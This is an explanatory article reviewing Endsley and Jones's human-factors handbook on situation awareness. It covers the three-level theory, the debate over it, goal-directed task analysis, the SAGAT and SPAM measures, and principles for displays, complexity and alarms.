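# Designing for Situation Awareness: Mica Endsley's method for designing systems that people must understand and control

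## The book and the theory of situation awareness behind it

*Designing for Situation Awareness* (third edition, 2025) is a design handbook by Mica Endsley and Debra Jones for engineers who build cockpits, control rooms, hospital equipment, command centres and cars. Endsley and Jones work in human factors, the branch of engineering that fits machines and jobs to the people who use them. The book's subject is situation awareness (SA), roughly an operator's grasp of what is going on and what is about to happen. An operator is anyone who runs or oversees a system, such as a pilot, air traffic controller, driver or nurse. Endsley wrote the best-known theory of SA, served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, and is president of SA Technologies, a company that works on such systems. Jones, who has also worked there, manages human engineering at Boeing's defence division.

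In the second edition, Endsley and Jones describe the problem they address: systems deliver masses of disorganised, low-level data, but the people in charge of them still lack what they need to know. A cockpit may show fuel quantity, fuel flow, wind and distance in four separate places, leaving the pilot to work out in her head whether she can still reach the alternate airport.

Endsley and Jones trace the gap to technology-centred design, in which engineers build each sensor or subsystem, give it its own display, and leave the operator to combine the information. That was tolerable when there was little information to combine. User-centred design starts from the person instead, and the book gives it three principles: designers should organise technology around the operator's goals, tasks and abilities; they should organise it around how people process information and make decisions; and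 the technology must keep the operator in control and aware of the state of the system. User-centred design does not mean building whatever users ask for, since users know their work but are seldom experts in display design. It also does not mean showing each item only when it is needed, because an operator who sees only the current item has no basis for anticipating the next one.

### What situation awareness is

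Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the relevant things within some stretch of space and time, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

For example, a controller might be watching two airliners whose tracks cross. Level 1 SA, perception, is knowing that both aircraft are at 33,000 feet, flying at 480 knots, and 40 nautical miles from the crossing point. Level 2, comprehension, is understanding that they have no vertical separation and that one of them should already have begun a climb the controller approved a minute ago. Level 3, projection, is knowing that both will reach the crossing point in five minutes unless somebody acts. She can fail at any level. She may never look at the second altitude, read it but not connect it with the missing climb, or see the conflict but misjudge how long she has.

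The levels need not come in that order. A controller who understands the traffic pattern can assume a likely altitude for an aircraft she has not checked, and she can use the same understanding to choose which altitude to check next. SA covers only the changing situation, so it does not include her knowledge of the separation rules. It also does not include her decisions. SA is separate from performance, since she can give a bad instruction despite excellent SA or get a good result by luck when her SA is poor. This distinction matters when critics call the concept circular.

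Endsley explained how people build this picture in her 1995 paper, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Attention limits the picture because people can take in only some of what is in front of them. Working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine their current thoughts, also limits it. A novice has to use that store to hold new facts, combine them with old ones, forecast what will happen, and choose what to do, all at once.

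Experts work around the limit with mental models, which are a person's stored understanding of how a system works. A controller who has watched thousands of heavy airliners climb recognises a slow climber and knows what will probably happen in the next few minutes, without calculating the climb. But if her model is wrong, she can confidently misread correct data. Expectations speed up perception but can also cause errors. A pilot who expects a clearance to a familiar altitude may hear that altitude when the controller has said another.

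A person's goals determine which model they use and which facts are relevant. The Society of Petroleum Engineers reported a talk in which Endsley used a drilling rig as an example. The driller, the drilling engineer and the logger out on the deck look for different information because they have different jobs, and they interpret it differently. A designer therefore needs to know who will use a display before deciding what it should contain.

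An operator has to alternate between goal-driven and data-driven processing. In goal-driven processing she looks for what her current goal requires, as when the controller searches for a gap in which to fit an arriving flight. In data-driven processing something in her surroundings, such as a flashing conflict alert, catches her attention and may make her change goals. If she only pursues goals, she will miss events that should make her drop them. Reacting only to events will keep her from finishing anything, because the brightest or loudest signal will keep drawing her away.

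### How people lose it, and the design process that follows

Endsley and Jones call the common causes of lost SA "SA demons". There are eight:

- Attentional tunnelling: the operator fixes on one problem or display and stops scanning the rest.
- Requisite memory trap: safe operation depends on the operator's remembering something that no display shows. At Los Angeles in 1991 a controller forgot that a commuter aircraft was waiting on a runway and cleared a jet to land on it.
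- Workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors: these reduce an attention and a working memory that were small to begin with.
- Data overload: data arrive faster than a person can sort them.
- Misplaced salience: colour, flashing and noise draw the eye or ear to things that matter less.
- Complexity creep: feature is added to feature until operators can no longer form an accurate idea of how the system works.
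- Errant mental models: the operator reads good data by the wrong model, for instance by believing that the autopilot is in a different mode.
- Out-of-the-loop syndrome: people overseeing automation notice its failures late and are slow to take over.

Most of these are faults that lie in equipment or that equipment can cause, and an engineer can do something about them. Outside aviation, exida's *Help your operators defeat the situation awareness demons* applies all eight to industrial alarm systems, where misplaced salience, for example, means an alarm with the wrong priority.

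Endsley and Jones propose a three-part process called SA-oriented design. Designers first interview a system's operators to find out what they need to know, using a procedure called goal-directed task analysis (GDTA). They then design the system according to a set of principles. Finally, they measure whether operators using the system have the SA they need, chiefly by freezing a simulation and asking the operators about it, a technique called SAGAT. If the results are poor, the designers revise the design.

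### Three editions

Endsley, Bolté and Jones (2003) published the 333-page first edition; Betty Bolté is not named on the later ones. The second edition, which SA Technologies dates to 2012 and some listings to 2011, contained 50 design principles and added chapters on training and on unmanned and remotely operated vehicles. In the third, published in March 2025, Endsley and Jones (2025) raise the number of design principles to 60, add 12 principles for training, and explain how their process can fit alongside agile development, in which teams build and revise software in short cycles.

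The first eleven chapters of the third edition cover the same subjects in the same order as those of the second, from user-centred design through alarms and automation to teams. One title has changed, from "Automation and Situation Awareness" to "Automation, AI and Situation Awareness". Most of the new material is about applications, with chapters on driving, healthcare, command and control, and augmented reality. The book has kept the three levels and the eight demons for two decades, so it matters a good deal to the whole book whether the theory behind them is sound.

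### The dispute over the concept

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, raised the main objection in the same journal issue that carried Endsley's model. He accepted SA as a description of something worth studying but objected to treating it as a cause, and called it in that role a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer". Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, an editorial introducing a later round of the argument, describe the circular reasoning that critics had in mind, in which loss of SA explains a pilot's error and the error is the evidence that he had lost SA.

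Endsley published three replies to her critics in 2015. Carsten and Vanderhaegen summarise one of them as a defence of SA as a valid and distinct construct, backed by theory, that helps to diagnose what is wrong with a design. If SA is distinct from performance, and a researcher can measure it by asking the controller where the aircraft are, then the score and the error are two observations that can disagree, and Flach's charge of circularity no longer applies. In most accident inquiries, however, nobody has measured SA, so an investigator who infers its loss from the wreckage is still open to that charge, even if researchers have measured SA in simulators.

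Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's own meta-analysis of 243 studies on situation awareness (SA). In 89% of the studies with objective measures, SA predicted performance, and the average correlation was 0.46. This means SA scores account for about a fifth of the variation in performance, which is respectable for a psychological measure but leaves much of the variation to other factors, such as skill, decisions and luck. Another meta-analysis, by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues, found that SA measures were not well correlated with performance. Endsley and Sasangohar object that it did not account for which aspects of SA should affect which aspects of performance.

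Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized SA as one of a wider group of "folk models", by which they meant common-sense labels that pass for explanations. They argued that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that they cannot be falsified, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Their detailed example was complacency about automation rather than SA.

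The first charge fits Endsley's model badly, because the model divides SA into three levels and a GDTA divides those into items as specific as an altitude or a missed climb. The second is weaker than it was, since the correlations could have been zero. Endsley and Sasangohar go further and say that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens debunked the whole critique in 2008. That seems too strong, because a good deal of evidence supports the third charge, about overstretching. SA has spread from design laboratories into accident reports and courtrooms. Sidney Dekker cites the case of Karl Lilgert, a Canadian ship's officer convicted in 2013 after prosecutors argued that he had failed in a duty to maintain SA.

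Dekker considers this a moral problem as well as a scientific one, because the term lets institutions blame an individual and ignore the system around him. Endsley replied in 2015 that the construct implies no blame and that researchers use it to find out what in a design misled people. Her book supports this, since most of the "demons" it lists are things for engineers to fix. But nothing in the theory prevents a prosecutor from using the term to assign blame.

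Nadine Sarter and David Woods, quoted by Carsten and Vanderhaegen, raise another difficulty that applies directly to a design handbook. The significance of data depends on its context, so trying to determine the most important contents of SA seems futile. In practice, the book addresses this with GDTA, which designers use to identify what a particular operator needs for a particular decision rather than to make a general list. This is reasonable for jobs whose goals are known in advance, but less complete for situations that nobody foresaw.

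The remaining disagreement is about where SA is located. Flach returned to the subject in *Situation Awareness* (2015), a commentary on Endsley that contrasts theories centred on structures in the mind with theories that treat the mind as a means of adapting to situations. Endsley replied that her model is not strictly "in the head", because it includes the operator acting on the world and learning from what happens. Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker want a bigger change. They argue for distributed SA, which belongs to the whole system of people and equipment and emerges from their interaction. On their view, an investigator should ask how information moved among the controller, her colleagues, the radar and the flight-plan computer, rather than who lost SA.

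Endsley replied bluntly that inanimate objects are not aware of anything. In her view, displays and computers are sources of SA, and data that a decision maker has not noticed are not part of that person's SA. She also worried that if SA need only exist somewhere in the system, designers might be satisfied that the computer holds the correct altitude even when the controller has never seen it. Her opponents said that she had misread them, because a property that emerges from interaction is not a fact stored in one component. She did allow an exception for an artefact that was itself a cognisant and independent decision maker. That exception had little practical importance in 2015, but it is more relevant to the current book, which has AI in a chapter title.

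Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2017), in *State-Of-Science*, reviewed individual, team and system models and concluded that no single approach suits every problem. This was a considerable concession from the side that had wanted to replace the individual view. Endsley's model suits an engineer deciding what to put on one controller's screen, who has to ask what that controller knows. It is less help to an investigator trying to work out why a group of competent people, who each understood their own part fairly well, let two aircraft collide.

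## Finding out what operators need to know, and testing whether they know it

Goal-directed task analysis (GDTA), the first stage of SA-oriented design, works out what an operator needs to know from her goals. The analyst asks what she is trying to achieve, what she must decide to achieve it, and what she would need to know to decide well. Starting from goals keeps the analysis from being tied to the current equipment. A controller asked what belongs on her screen will probably begin with what is already on it, and an observer watching her work sees the steps that today's equipment demands. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a step-by-step protocol for GDTA written by Jones and Endsley.

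### Goals instead of tasks

Tasks change when the equipment changes. Pilots navigate differently in an automated cockpit than in an older one, but in both they need to know where the aircraft is and how far it is off course. A designer who worked from a list of the old tasks would tend to rebuild the old cockpit. Traditional task analysis also assumes that work runs in sequence, whereas operators switch between goals as events require, so a GDTA chart has no timeline and no fixed order of priority. Predicting what an enemy will do counts as a goal, but filling in a report does not.

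The analyst records what operators would ideally like to know, even if no current system can supply it. Jones and Endsley argue that considering only what existing technology provides would artificially limit the answers. The analyst also leaves out how the operator gets each item, because that varies between people and systems.

The chart is a tree with one overall goal at the top and usually three to six main goals below it, each with its own subgoals. Under each subgoal, the analyst lists the decisions as questions. Yes-or-no questions do not normally qualify, so a commander's question would be how the enemy's options will affect his own objectives, rather than whether he has all the information he needs about those options. The analyst also leaves out questions that ask for a single fact, because the fact is itself an SA requirement. Under each decision, the analyst lists the SA requirements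 by level, with projections first, then comprehension, then the data they depend on. If a subgoal or a block of information recurs, the analyst writes it out once and "calls it out" by name everywhere else.

### From the first interview to the finished chart

The protocol has eight steps:

1. Analysts read manuals, job descriptions and performance standards, so that they can follow the operators' jargon. They try not to settle in advance what the goals must be.
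2. They interview experts one at a time, since a talkative participant can drown out a quiet one. Two interviewers work together, one asking questions while the other checks the notes, and they stop after two hours at most.
3. They sort their notes into groups and draft a goal hierarchy, which they expect to be wrong in places.
4. They add decisions and SA requirements, using manuals to fill holes. They do this with caution, because manuals describe procedures.
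5. They take the draft back to experts, showing each one the goal hierarchy and then a single section. The whole chart tends to overwhelm people.
6. They revise the chart and merge goals that overlap. Planning and replanning, for example, rarely need separate main goals.
7. They repeat steps 5 and 6 until the chart is complete, updating it before the next participant sees it.
8. They send the result to a larger group of experts, who look for errors and omissions. They can also watch experienced people at work, and should be able to trace whatever an operator does or looks up to some part of the chart.

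In the last step, some experts will say they never use a certain item. The analyst keeps it if others use it, because the design has to serve everyone who may hold the job. Analysts also keep every information requirement when they merge two goals, so it is easier to add to a chart than to cut from it.

Follow-up questions are important because experts tend to name raw data. If a pilot says she needs altitude, the analyst asks why, and she explains that she compares it with her assigned altitude and with the terrain below. Altitude stays on the chart as a Level 1 item, but the analyst adds deviation from assigned altitude and deviation from terrain above it as Level 2 requirements. The designer now knows that an altitude readout alone leaves the pilot to work out both differences in her head. The analyst also works down from judgements to data. If an officer says he needs to know the enemy's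 strengths, the analyst asks what facts about the enemy go into that judgement.

### An intelligence officer's question

Jones and Endsley show one branch from the chart for an Army intelligence officer. The subgoal is to determine whether his assets (the patrols, sensors and so on that he can send out) can collect the information he needs. The question beneath it is "Can I safely deploy my assets?"

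The stack starts with a projection of how safe the assets will be once he deploys them. To judge that, he needs to know how risky the area is, whether the assets can move stealthily, and how much security they will need. The risk depends on what the enemy is likely to do, whether it could counterattack, the terrain, the weather, and the range of communications. Stealth depends on cover, which varies with terrain and time of year. To work out how much security the assets need, he has to know what protection is available, how long the collection will take, and how accessible the area is.

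"Weather" here is a callout, meaning that it is defined in full once and any other subgoal can refer to that definition. The definition has about twenty entries, including icing, cloud ceiling, moon phases and sandstorms. A designer can see from this branch that the officer needs information about enemy activity, terrain and weather together when deciding where to send a patrol, even if three separate systems supply it.

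The example breaks one of the protocol's own rules, because the officer's question can be answered with yes or no. Changing it to "How safely can I deploy my assets?" would fix that without altering any requirements, so the mistake does little harm. But if the people who developed the method can make such a mistake in a published example, less practised analysts probably will too.

### GDTA in four kinds of work

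In 1994, Endsley and her colleague Rodgers applied GDTA to en route air traffic control, the handling of aircraft between airports. They produced a list of SA requirements at all three levels for designing displays and training. In a doctoral thesis, *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis*, Nasser-Dine (2021) credits them with adding the step that divides goals into subgoals.

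In the Army, analysts drew up separate charts for different jobs. The operations officer's overall goal is to plan and execute the mission, and his three main goals are to develop a plan, provide for ongoing operations, and accomplish the mission with the fewest casualties. The brigade intelligence officer has goals such as determining how the environment will affect friendly forces. In 2001, Strater and colleagues analysed a job further down the hierarchy, that of platoon leader. For one subgoal, projecting enemy behaviour, a platoon leader needed more than 30 items of information, from doorways, rubble and booby traps to the projected safety of routes.

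In *Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking*, Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021) analysed docking at one wharf in Trois-Rivières, on the Saint Lawrence River. The wharf lies at right angles to the river, so a ship has to turn 90 degrees to enter the dock. They interviewed eight pilots, who averaged 13.9 years' experience, by video for 60 to 120 minutes each, using navigation maps and a recording of a docking to help them remember. The resulting chart had 8 main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 SA requirements, of which 80 were at Level 1, 26 at Level 2 and only 10 at Level 3.

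Pilots who arrive from upstream dock in one of two ways, depending on factors such as the size of the ship and the speed of the wind and water, but all eight pilots had similar goals and information requirements. This is decent evidence for analysing goals, because a task analysis would have produced two different lists. However, some of the main goals on the chart, such as "Obtain docking permission" and "Moor the tugs to the vessel", are closer to tasks. The Level 1 items also include the electronic chart display, although the protocol excludes sources of information.

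Abd Hamid and Waterson, in *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis to Identify Situation Awareness Requirements*, applied the method to a job that has few displays. They studied advanced paramedics in England, who decide whether to treat patients on the spot or refer them elsewhere. They spent 40 hours riding with two paramedics, then interviewed fifteen paramedics and three dispatch staff. They concluded that the patient serves as the main display, through skin colour, breathing sounds and temperature. The analysis also revealed a disagreement about the job's purpose. A national target measured paramedics by response time, which concerns only the first goal on the goal chart, whereas a measure of clinical outcome would have given more weight to how they concluded a patient's care.

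### Weaknesses of the analysis

GDTA takes a lot of work. Jones and Endsley say it commonly takes 3 to 10 interview sessions, and operators' time is hard to get. The paramedics' work was so unpredictable that the researchers could interview each of them only once. Each new participant checked the structure built from earlier interviews, but nobody returned to check the revisions.

The result also depends on who takes part. Haffaci and colleagues could not watch any dockings because of COVID-19 restrictions, and they warn that pilots working from memory may have left out things they know but cannot put into words. All eight pilots were highly experienced, so a novice might attend to different things. Jones and Endsley concede that both analysts and experts bring "a fair degree of subjectivity", and add that all methods of this kind share the problem. Two teams could analyse the same job separately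 and compare charts to see how much the results depend on the analyst, but neither the ship study nor the paramedic study did this.

The most detailed criticism concerns how analysts sort items into levels. Nasser-Dine reviewed 87 papers on GDTA published between 1993 and 2019 and found none that gave a rule for it. The air traffic control chart lists "projected time in airspace" under comprehension, although it is a projection. A later air traffic control study put fuel sufficiency at Level 2, but whether a pilot has enough fuel depends on how far she still has to fly. The platoon chart puts "enemy strength" at Level 2 and "enemy combat power" at Level 3 without explaining the difference. Nasser-Dine found that the published instructions say too little about how to get from one step to the next, define goals and requirements too loosely to apply, and offer no practical guide to the levels.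 The proposed remedy borrows from ISO 15939, an international standard that describes how raw measurements become information for decisions. Nasser-Dine tested the resulting rules on only two cases.

Jones and Endsley tell analysts not to worry much about levels, which they treat as an aid to thinking. For example, the current distance between two aircraft is a Level 2 requirement, while their projected distance further along the flight paths is a Level 3 requirement. They are probably right about designing a display, because fuel sufficiency belongs on it at either level. Levels matter more when somebody tests the display. A failure at Level 1 suggests that the display needs better alerts, and a failure at Level 3 suggests that it needs better predictions, so an item assigned to the wrong level could lead the designer to look for the wrong fault.

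### Turning the chart into a test

Endsley and Jones check a design with SAGAT, a test whose questions come from the chart. Endsley describes the procedure in *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements*. Operators work in a realistic simulation. At random times the experimenters freeze it, blank all the displays and ask the operators a rapid series of questions. They then score the answers against the simulation's data for that moment. The random timing makes it hard for operators to prepare, and the blank screens stop them from reading off the answers.

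Haffaci and colleagues made their docking chart for this purpose. A pilot might be asked where the ship is now (Level 1), how far its speed over the ground differs from the desired speed (Level 2), and what its speed will be at the turn (Level 3). A simulator can supply all three answers. Another item on the chart is whether outside conditions will have a low, neutral or high impact on the ship's drift. A simulator can answer that less easily, so an expert has to decide what counts as correct. This makes SAGAT less objective at Level 2 than at Level 1.

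Asking operators how aware they felt would be much easier. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a set of rating scales completed after a trial. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, includes the findings of Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis comparing objective and self-rated SA. Most of the studies she examined found no significant correlation between SART and objective scores, though a few found moderate correlations. Endsley's explanation is that people rate their confidence and workload, which makes sense, since people can't report what they failed to notice. In one study, self-ratings correlated positively with people's confidence in their answers and negatively with the accuracy of those answers. A design team might still collect self-ratings alongside SAGAT scores to find out where operators are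 confident and wrong.

The main alternative to SAGAT among objective measures is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible while the experimenter asks one question at a time, and the operator may put off each question until she is ready. SPAM measures how quickly she answers as well as whether she is right, so she gets credit for knowing where to look. Endsley (2021) compared the two methods in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*.

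| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| During questions | Simulation frozen, displays blank | Simulation running, displays visible |
| Studies that detected an expected difference in SA | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies that found harm to performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance, counting only significant and near-significant results | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The SAGAT figure in the second row comes from 152 studies. It rises to 94% for the 64 studies that ran SAGAT as Endsley prescribes, with freezes during the trial, enough participants, and separate analysis by level or by question. These percentages are only a rough guide. An accurate measure counts as a failure when a new display makes no difference to SA, which lowers the percentage. Journals are also more likely to publish studies that found what the researchers expected, which raises it. Both problems affect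 both methods, so the gap between SAGAT and SPAM is more trustworthy than either percentage.

### Memory, interruption and the missing results

Operators answer SAGAT questions from memory because the screens are blank, so a high score might reflect a good memory more than a good grasp of the situation. Endsley looked for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory and found none, which fits her account of mental models. She did find that SPAM scores were correlated with workload. Operators who can postpone a SPAM question may also answer it only at calm moments, when their SA is likely to be best.

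Freezing a simulation might also disrupt the work being studied. Endsley's answer is the 0 of 11 in the table, which covers performance and workload, but some critics worry that the freezes could change SA itself. For example, a controller who has just had to give the altitude of a second aircraft may keep an eye on it once the simulation resumes. *Measuring Situation Awareness* treats this as an open question and calls for more research. It also notes that all the evidence it found for SAGAT's validity came from Endsley's own two meta-analyses, though these draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers. It still rates SAGAT as the best supported of the 38 measures it covers.

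The evidence that SA scores predict performance has a more serious weakness. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined 38 of the papers behind Endsley's figures. She had counted a paper as fully supporting a measure if at least one of its correlations was significant, and had left non-significant correlations out of her averages. This makes a modest effect look very dependable. The median study had 24 participants and reported three correlations for each measure. If the true correlation is 0.29, one test on 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance, and the chance that at least one of three independent tests does so is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%.

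When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations between SA and performance, the average fell from Endsley's 0.46 to 0.29. At that level, SA scores account for about 8% of the variation in performance, rather than about 20%. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

Endsley's reason for selecting results was that not all SA is relevant to every measure of performance. This is reasonable, since a controller who has lost track of one aircraft's fuel may still keep it well away from the others. But she used the results to decide what was relevant. GDTA offers a better way, because the chart already shows which items bear on which decisions. Researchers could use it to choose the relevant pairs before they collect data, and then report every pair, including those that fail.

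Because the questions come from a GDTA, each SAGAT study in effect uses a new test. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a review of 15 instruments, found five studies of SAGAT's measurement properties but could not pool them because their questions differed. It called all the instruments promising but recommended none, because there was too little high-quality evidence that their content covered what it should. A good score from one SAGAT questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about the next. And if the GDTA misses something operators need to know, the test will miss it too, and the omission will go unnoticed.

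SAGAT also normally requires a simulator, because the experimenter must be able to freeze the task. In live trials, testers have to rely instead on questions asked during the work, observers' ratings, or physiological measures such as eye tracking, which mainly shows what a person has looked at. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) argues that test and evaluation specialists should agree now on standards for measuring the SA of single operators, because measurement is likely to become harder as people work in teams with AI.

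## Principles for displays, uncertainty, complexity and alarms

A finished GDTA chart shows what an operator needs to know, but not where to put that information, how to display it or what to leave off the screen. The book's design principles cover those decisions. SA Technologies describes them as an addition to traditional design guidance, so a designer still needs the ordinary rules about legible type, colour and controls within reach.

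### From a list of requirements to a screen

Endsley and Jones's general principles begin with grouping the information that each goal requires. A pilot working out whether she can reach the alternate airport, for example, should find fuel, wind and distance together. This counters data overload, because she does not have to search pages built for other purposes, and removes a memory trap, because she does not have to remember a number from one page to the next. Endsley warns, however, that putting data on the same display achieves little unless the designer also turns them into something meaningful.

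Designers should show Level 2 information directly. In *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots*, Endsley, Farley and colleagues (1998) used GDTA to work out what airline pilots need to know. Altitude is a simple example of how such a requirement becomes a display. If an aircraft is cleared to 33,000 feet and is at 31,400, a conventional display leaves the pilot to subtract one altitude from the other, while a better one shows that the aircraft is 1,600 feet below its cleared altitude, perhaps as a gap between a pointer and a marker. The display should still show the actual altitude because the pilot needs it for other goals, such as clearing terrain.

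The next principle is to help with projection, which Endsley describes as mentally taxing and difficult for novices. An aircraft 1,600 feet below its target altitude will reach it in two minutes if it climbs at 800 feet a minute. If the climb slows to 200 feet a minute, it will need eight minutes, and after five it will still be 600 feet low. A display that shows where the aircraft will be in five minutes spares the pilot this arithmetic when workload or fatigue makes it hardest. The forecast is based on a constant climb rate, though, and a pilot who doesn't know that may trust it too much.

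Hospital monitors show what happens without these principles. Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020), in *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, point out that a standard monitor has one indicator per sensor. A reading of 94 means something different for pulse rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and brain activity. The anaesthetist has to read the numbers one by one and combine them to understand the patient's condition, usually in glances of a second or two.

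Organising a screen around one goal can make an operator neglect the others, so the book also calls for a permanent overview of all goals. This is the main defence against attentional tunnelling. The overview seems important because failing to monitor or observe available data caused about 30% of SA errors in Endsley's figures for pilots and controllers, more than any other single cause. The most common reason for this failure was distraction by another task.

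An overview helps only if something in it can draw the operator's attention away from her current task. Designers must therefore balance goal-driven and data-driven attention by reserving bright colours, flashing and sound for events that should make her change goals. If they also use these cues for routine messages, they create what Endsley calls the demon of misplaced salience.

Another general principle is to make the cues that identify a type of situation prominent. JPT's *Complexity Decreases Situation Awareness, Increases Human Error* explains that people remember classes of situations and often base their decisions on them. A flat heart trace, for example, could mean that the patient's heart has stopped or that an electrode has come off. A pulse reading from a finger sensor distinguishes the two, so it should be displayed prominently next to the trace. This helps counter errant mental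 models, since a nurse who picks the wrong class will misread the information that follows. But designers can do this only for situations they have thought of.

### What makes a system complex

Complexity harms all three levels of SA. It gives operators more to search through and makes it harder for them to form the mental model they need for comprehension and projection. Endsley and Jones divide complexity into three kinds, because designers have to know where it lies to reduce it.

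A machine's system complexity grows with the number of parts, how much they affect one another, how fast they change and how hard they are to predict. Operational complexity is the portion that a person must deal with to do a particular job. An automatic gearbox is more complicated than a manual one, but it makes a car easier to drive. It also makes the car harder to repair, so the same machine can have low operational complexity for a driver and high operational complexity for a mechanic.

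Apparent complexity is how complicated the system seems to the person using it, and it has three parts:

- Cognitive complexity is the difficulty of the logic she must understand in order to interpret the system and predict what it will do.
- Display complexity comes from how much is on the screen and how well the designer has arranged it.
- Task complexity is the number and difficulty of the steps she must take to get something done.

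These kinds of complexity can vary separately. A hospital pump that feeds a drug into a vein might have only one number on its screen and two buttons. It looks simple because its display complexity is very low. But if the buttons do different things in each of five modes, its cognitive complexity is high, and a nurse may need a dozen presses to change a dose.

A complicated system can seem simple because people deal with it through a mental model, which can leave out most of the machinery. A driver who believes that pressing the pedal harder makes the car go faster may know nothing about the fuel injection or the software that controls it, yet her predictions are nearly always right because engineers made the car behave consistently. Experience also reduces apparent complexity. An experienced air traffic controller sees a few familiar patterns on a screen where a trainee sees forty separate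 aircraft.

Designers can safely hide a machine's complexity only if the operator's simple model of it still gives the right predictions. A clean appearance does not ensure this. If the machine behaves differently under some rare condition, the simple model fails and the operator has to deal with the hidden complexity all at once, possibly in an emergency. Because the condition is rare, she is unlikely to have learned the exception from experience.

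### Reducing complexity

The book's first remedy is to resist adding features, because each one can interact with those already there. Suppose a pump has five optional functions that can each be on or off and can change how the others behave, giving 32 combinations. Adding three more functions raises the number to 256, far more than a nurse will ever encounter or a trainer could demonstrate.

Endsley and Jones are right about this, but engineers often can't act on it. Customers compare feature lists before they buy, and the person who designs the display seldom decides what goes on the list. The fallback is to keep the functions that operators use often within easy reach and move the rest out of the way.

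Designers should also keep the logic consistent, so that the same action has the same effect everywhere, and limit the number of branches, the points where the system's behaviour depends on a condition. Autopilot mode changes that pilots describe as difficult tend to have many branches. However, removing a branch to simplify the logic can make the system more dangerous. A pump, for example, may need a different dose limit for children.

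Matching functions to the operator's goals reduces both cognitive and task complexity. For example, a nurse wants to deliver a certain dose over a certain time. If the pump accepts only a flow rate, she has to calculate the rate herself and may get it wrong. The goal chart helps with this matching because it describes the job in the operator's terms.

Endsley and Jones advise reducing display density without separating information that people use together. If a designer splits one crowded page into four, each page is simpler, but the operator must now move between them and remember what she saw. A sensible first step is to remove data that appear nowhere in the GDTA, since operators don't need them. After that, replacing several numbers with the Level 2 judgement they support can make the display both less dense and more useful.

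### Missing, old and unreliable data

Combining data into a single value can hide uncertainty about the inputs. The 1,600-foot deviation, for example, is only as reliable as the two altitudes used to calculate it. Under the book's principles on uncertainty, designers should show when data are missing, how old the data are and how far the operator should trust them, including when the system has combined several sources.

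Missing data are dangerous when people can mistake them for good news. An empty area on a commander's map could mean that no enemy is there or that nobody has looked, and the map should distinguish the two, for instance by shading the areas that no sensor has covered. For old data, the display should at least show when they were collected. If a scout reported a vehicle's position 40 minutes ago and the vehicle can travel at 30 kilometres an hour, it could now be anywhere within 20 kilometres of that position. A circle that grows with time would show this better than a fixed symbol at the last known position.

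Every mark that shows uncertainty makes the display more complex, so it makes sense to be selective. A designer could show uncertainty prominently where it might change a decision and leave the rest for the operator to look up.

### Alarms

If a fault is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when it detects nearly every fault. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and the monitor detects 99% of faults but gives a false alarm in 2% of the checks without one. In 100,000 checks, it will detect 99 of the 100 faults and give 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. Fewer than 5% of its alarms will be real.

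Perfect sensitivity would add only one true alarm to this total. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms is therefore one of the book's firmest recommendations.

Operators learn from experience how far to trust an alarm. Tscholl and colleagues describe alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff hear alarms so often that they stop noticing even correct ones. When the researchers asked 137 anaesthetists and anaesthesia nurses about the ideal monitor, the answers included an absence of false alarms. Ignoring an alarm that is wrong 95% of the time is fairly reasonable, and urging people to be vigilant will not make the alarm more accurate.

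Because people doubt alarms, they look for other evidence before acting, so Endsley and Jones want designers to put the relevant data close to the alarm. In the illustration, suppose the monitor sounded only when a second sensor with the same error rates agreed, and the sensors made their errors independently. There would be about 98 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 71% would be real, but the monitor would miss one more fault. If both sensors fail for the same reason, such as vibration, the improvement will be much smaller.

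Faults are harder to diagnose when many alarms sound together. One failed pump, for example, can trigger alarms for pressure, flow and temperature within seconds. A list showing the order in which the alarms began and the parts of the plant they concern helps the operator find the original fault. The book also advises against making people depend on alarms. A display of trends would let the operator see the pressure falling before it crosses the limit.

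### Redesigning a maintenance control centre

The book illustrates its general principles with the redesign of an MCC, apparently a Maintenance Control Center of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Staff at these centres look after the radars, radios and navigation aids that air traffic control depends on. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) explains that this equipment is scattered among remote sites, control rooms and equipment rooms, so specialists monitor much of it from a distance.

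*Situation Awareness in Airway Facilities* (Truitt and Ahlstrom, 2000) describes the kinds of fault these principles address. The FAA report concerned plans to merge the country's 42 MCCs into three larger centres. The workstation at Kansas City had separate systems for monitoring equipment, automating maintenance, tracking events, following the weather and paging staff. Weather affected the equipment more than any other outside factor, but most specialists had no real-time weather information and relied on television broadcasts such as The Weather Channel. Many had no adequate way to track which technicians or spare parts were available.

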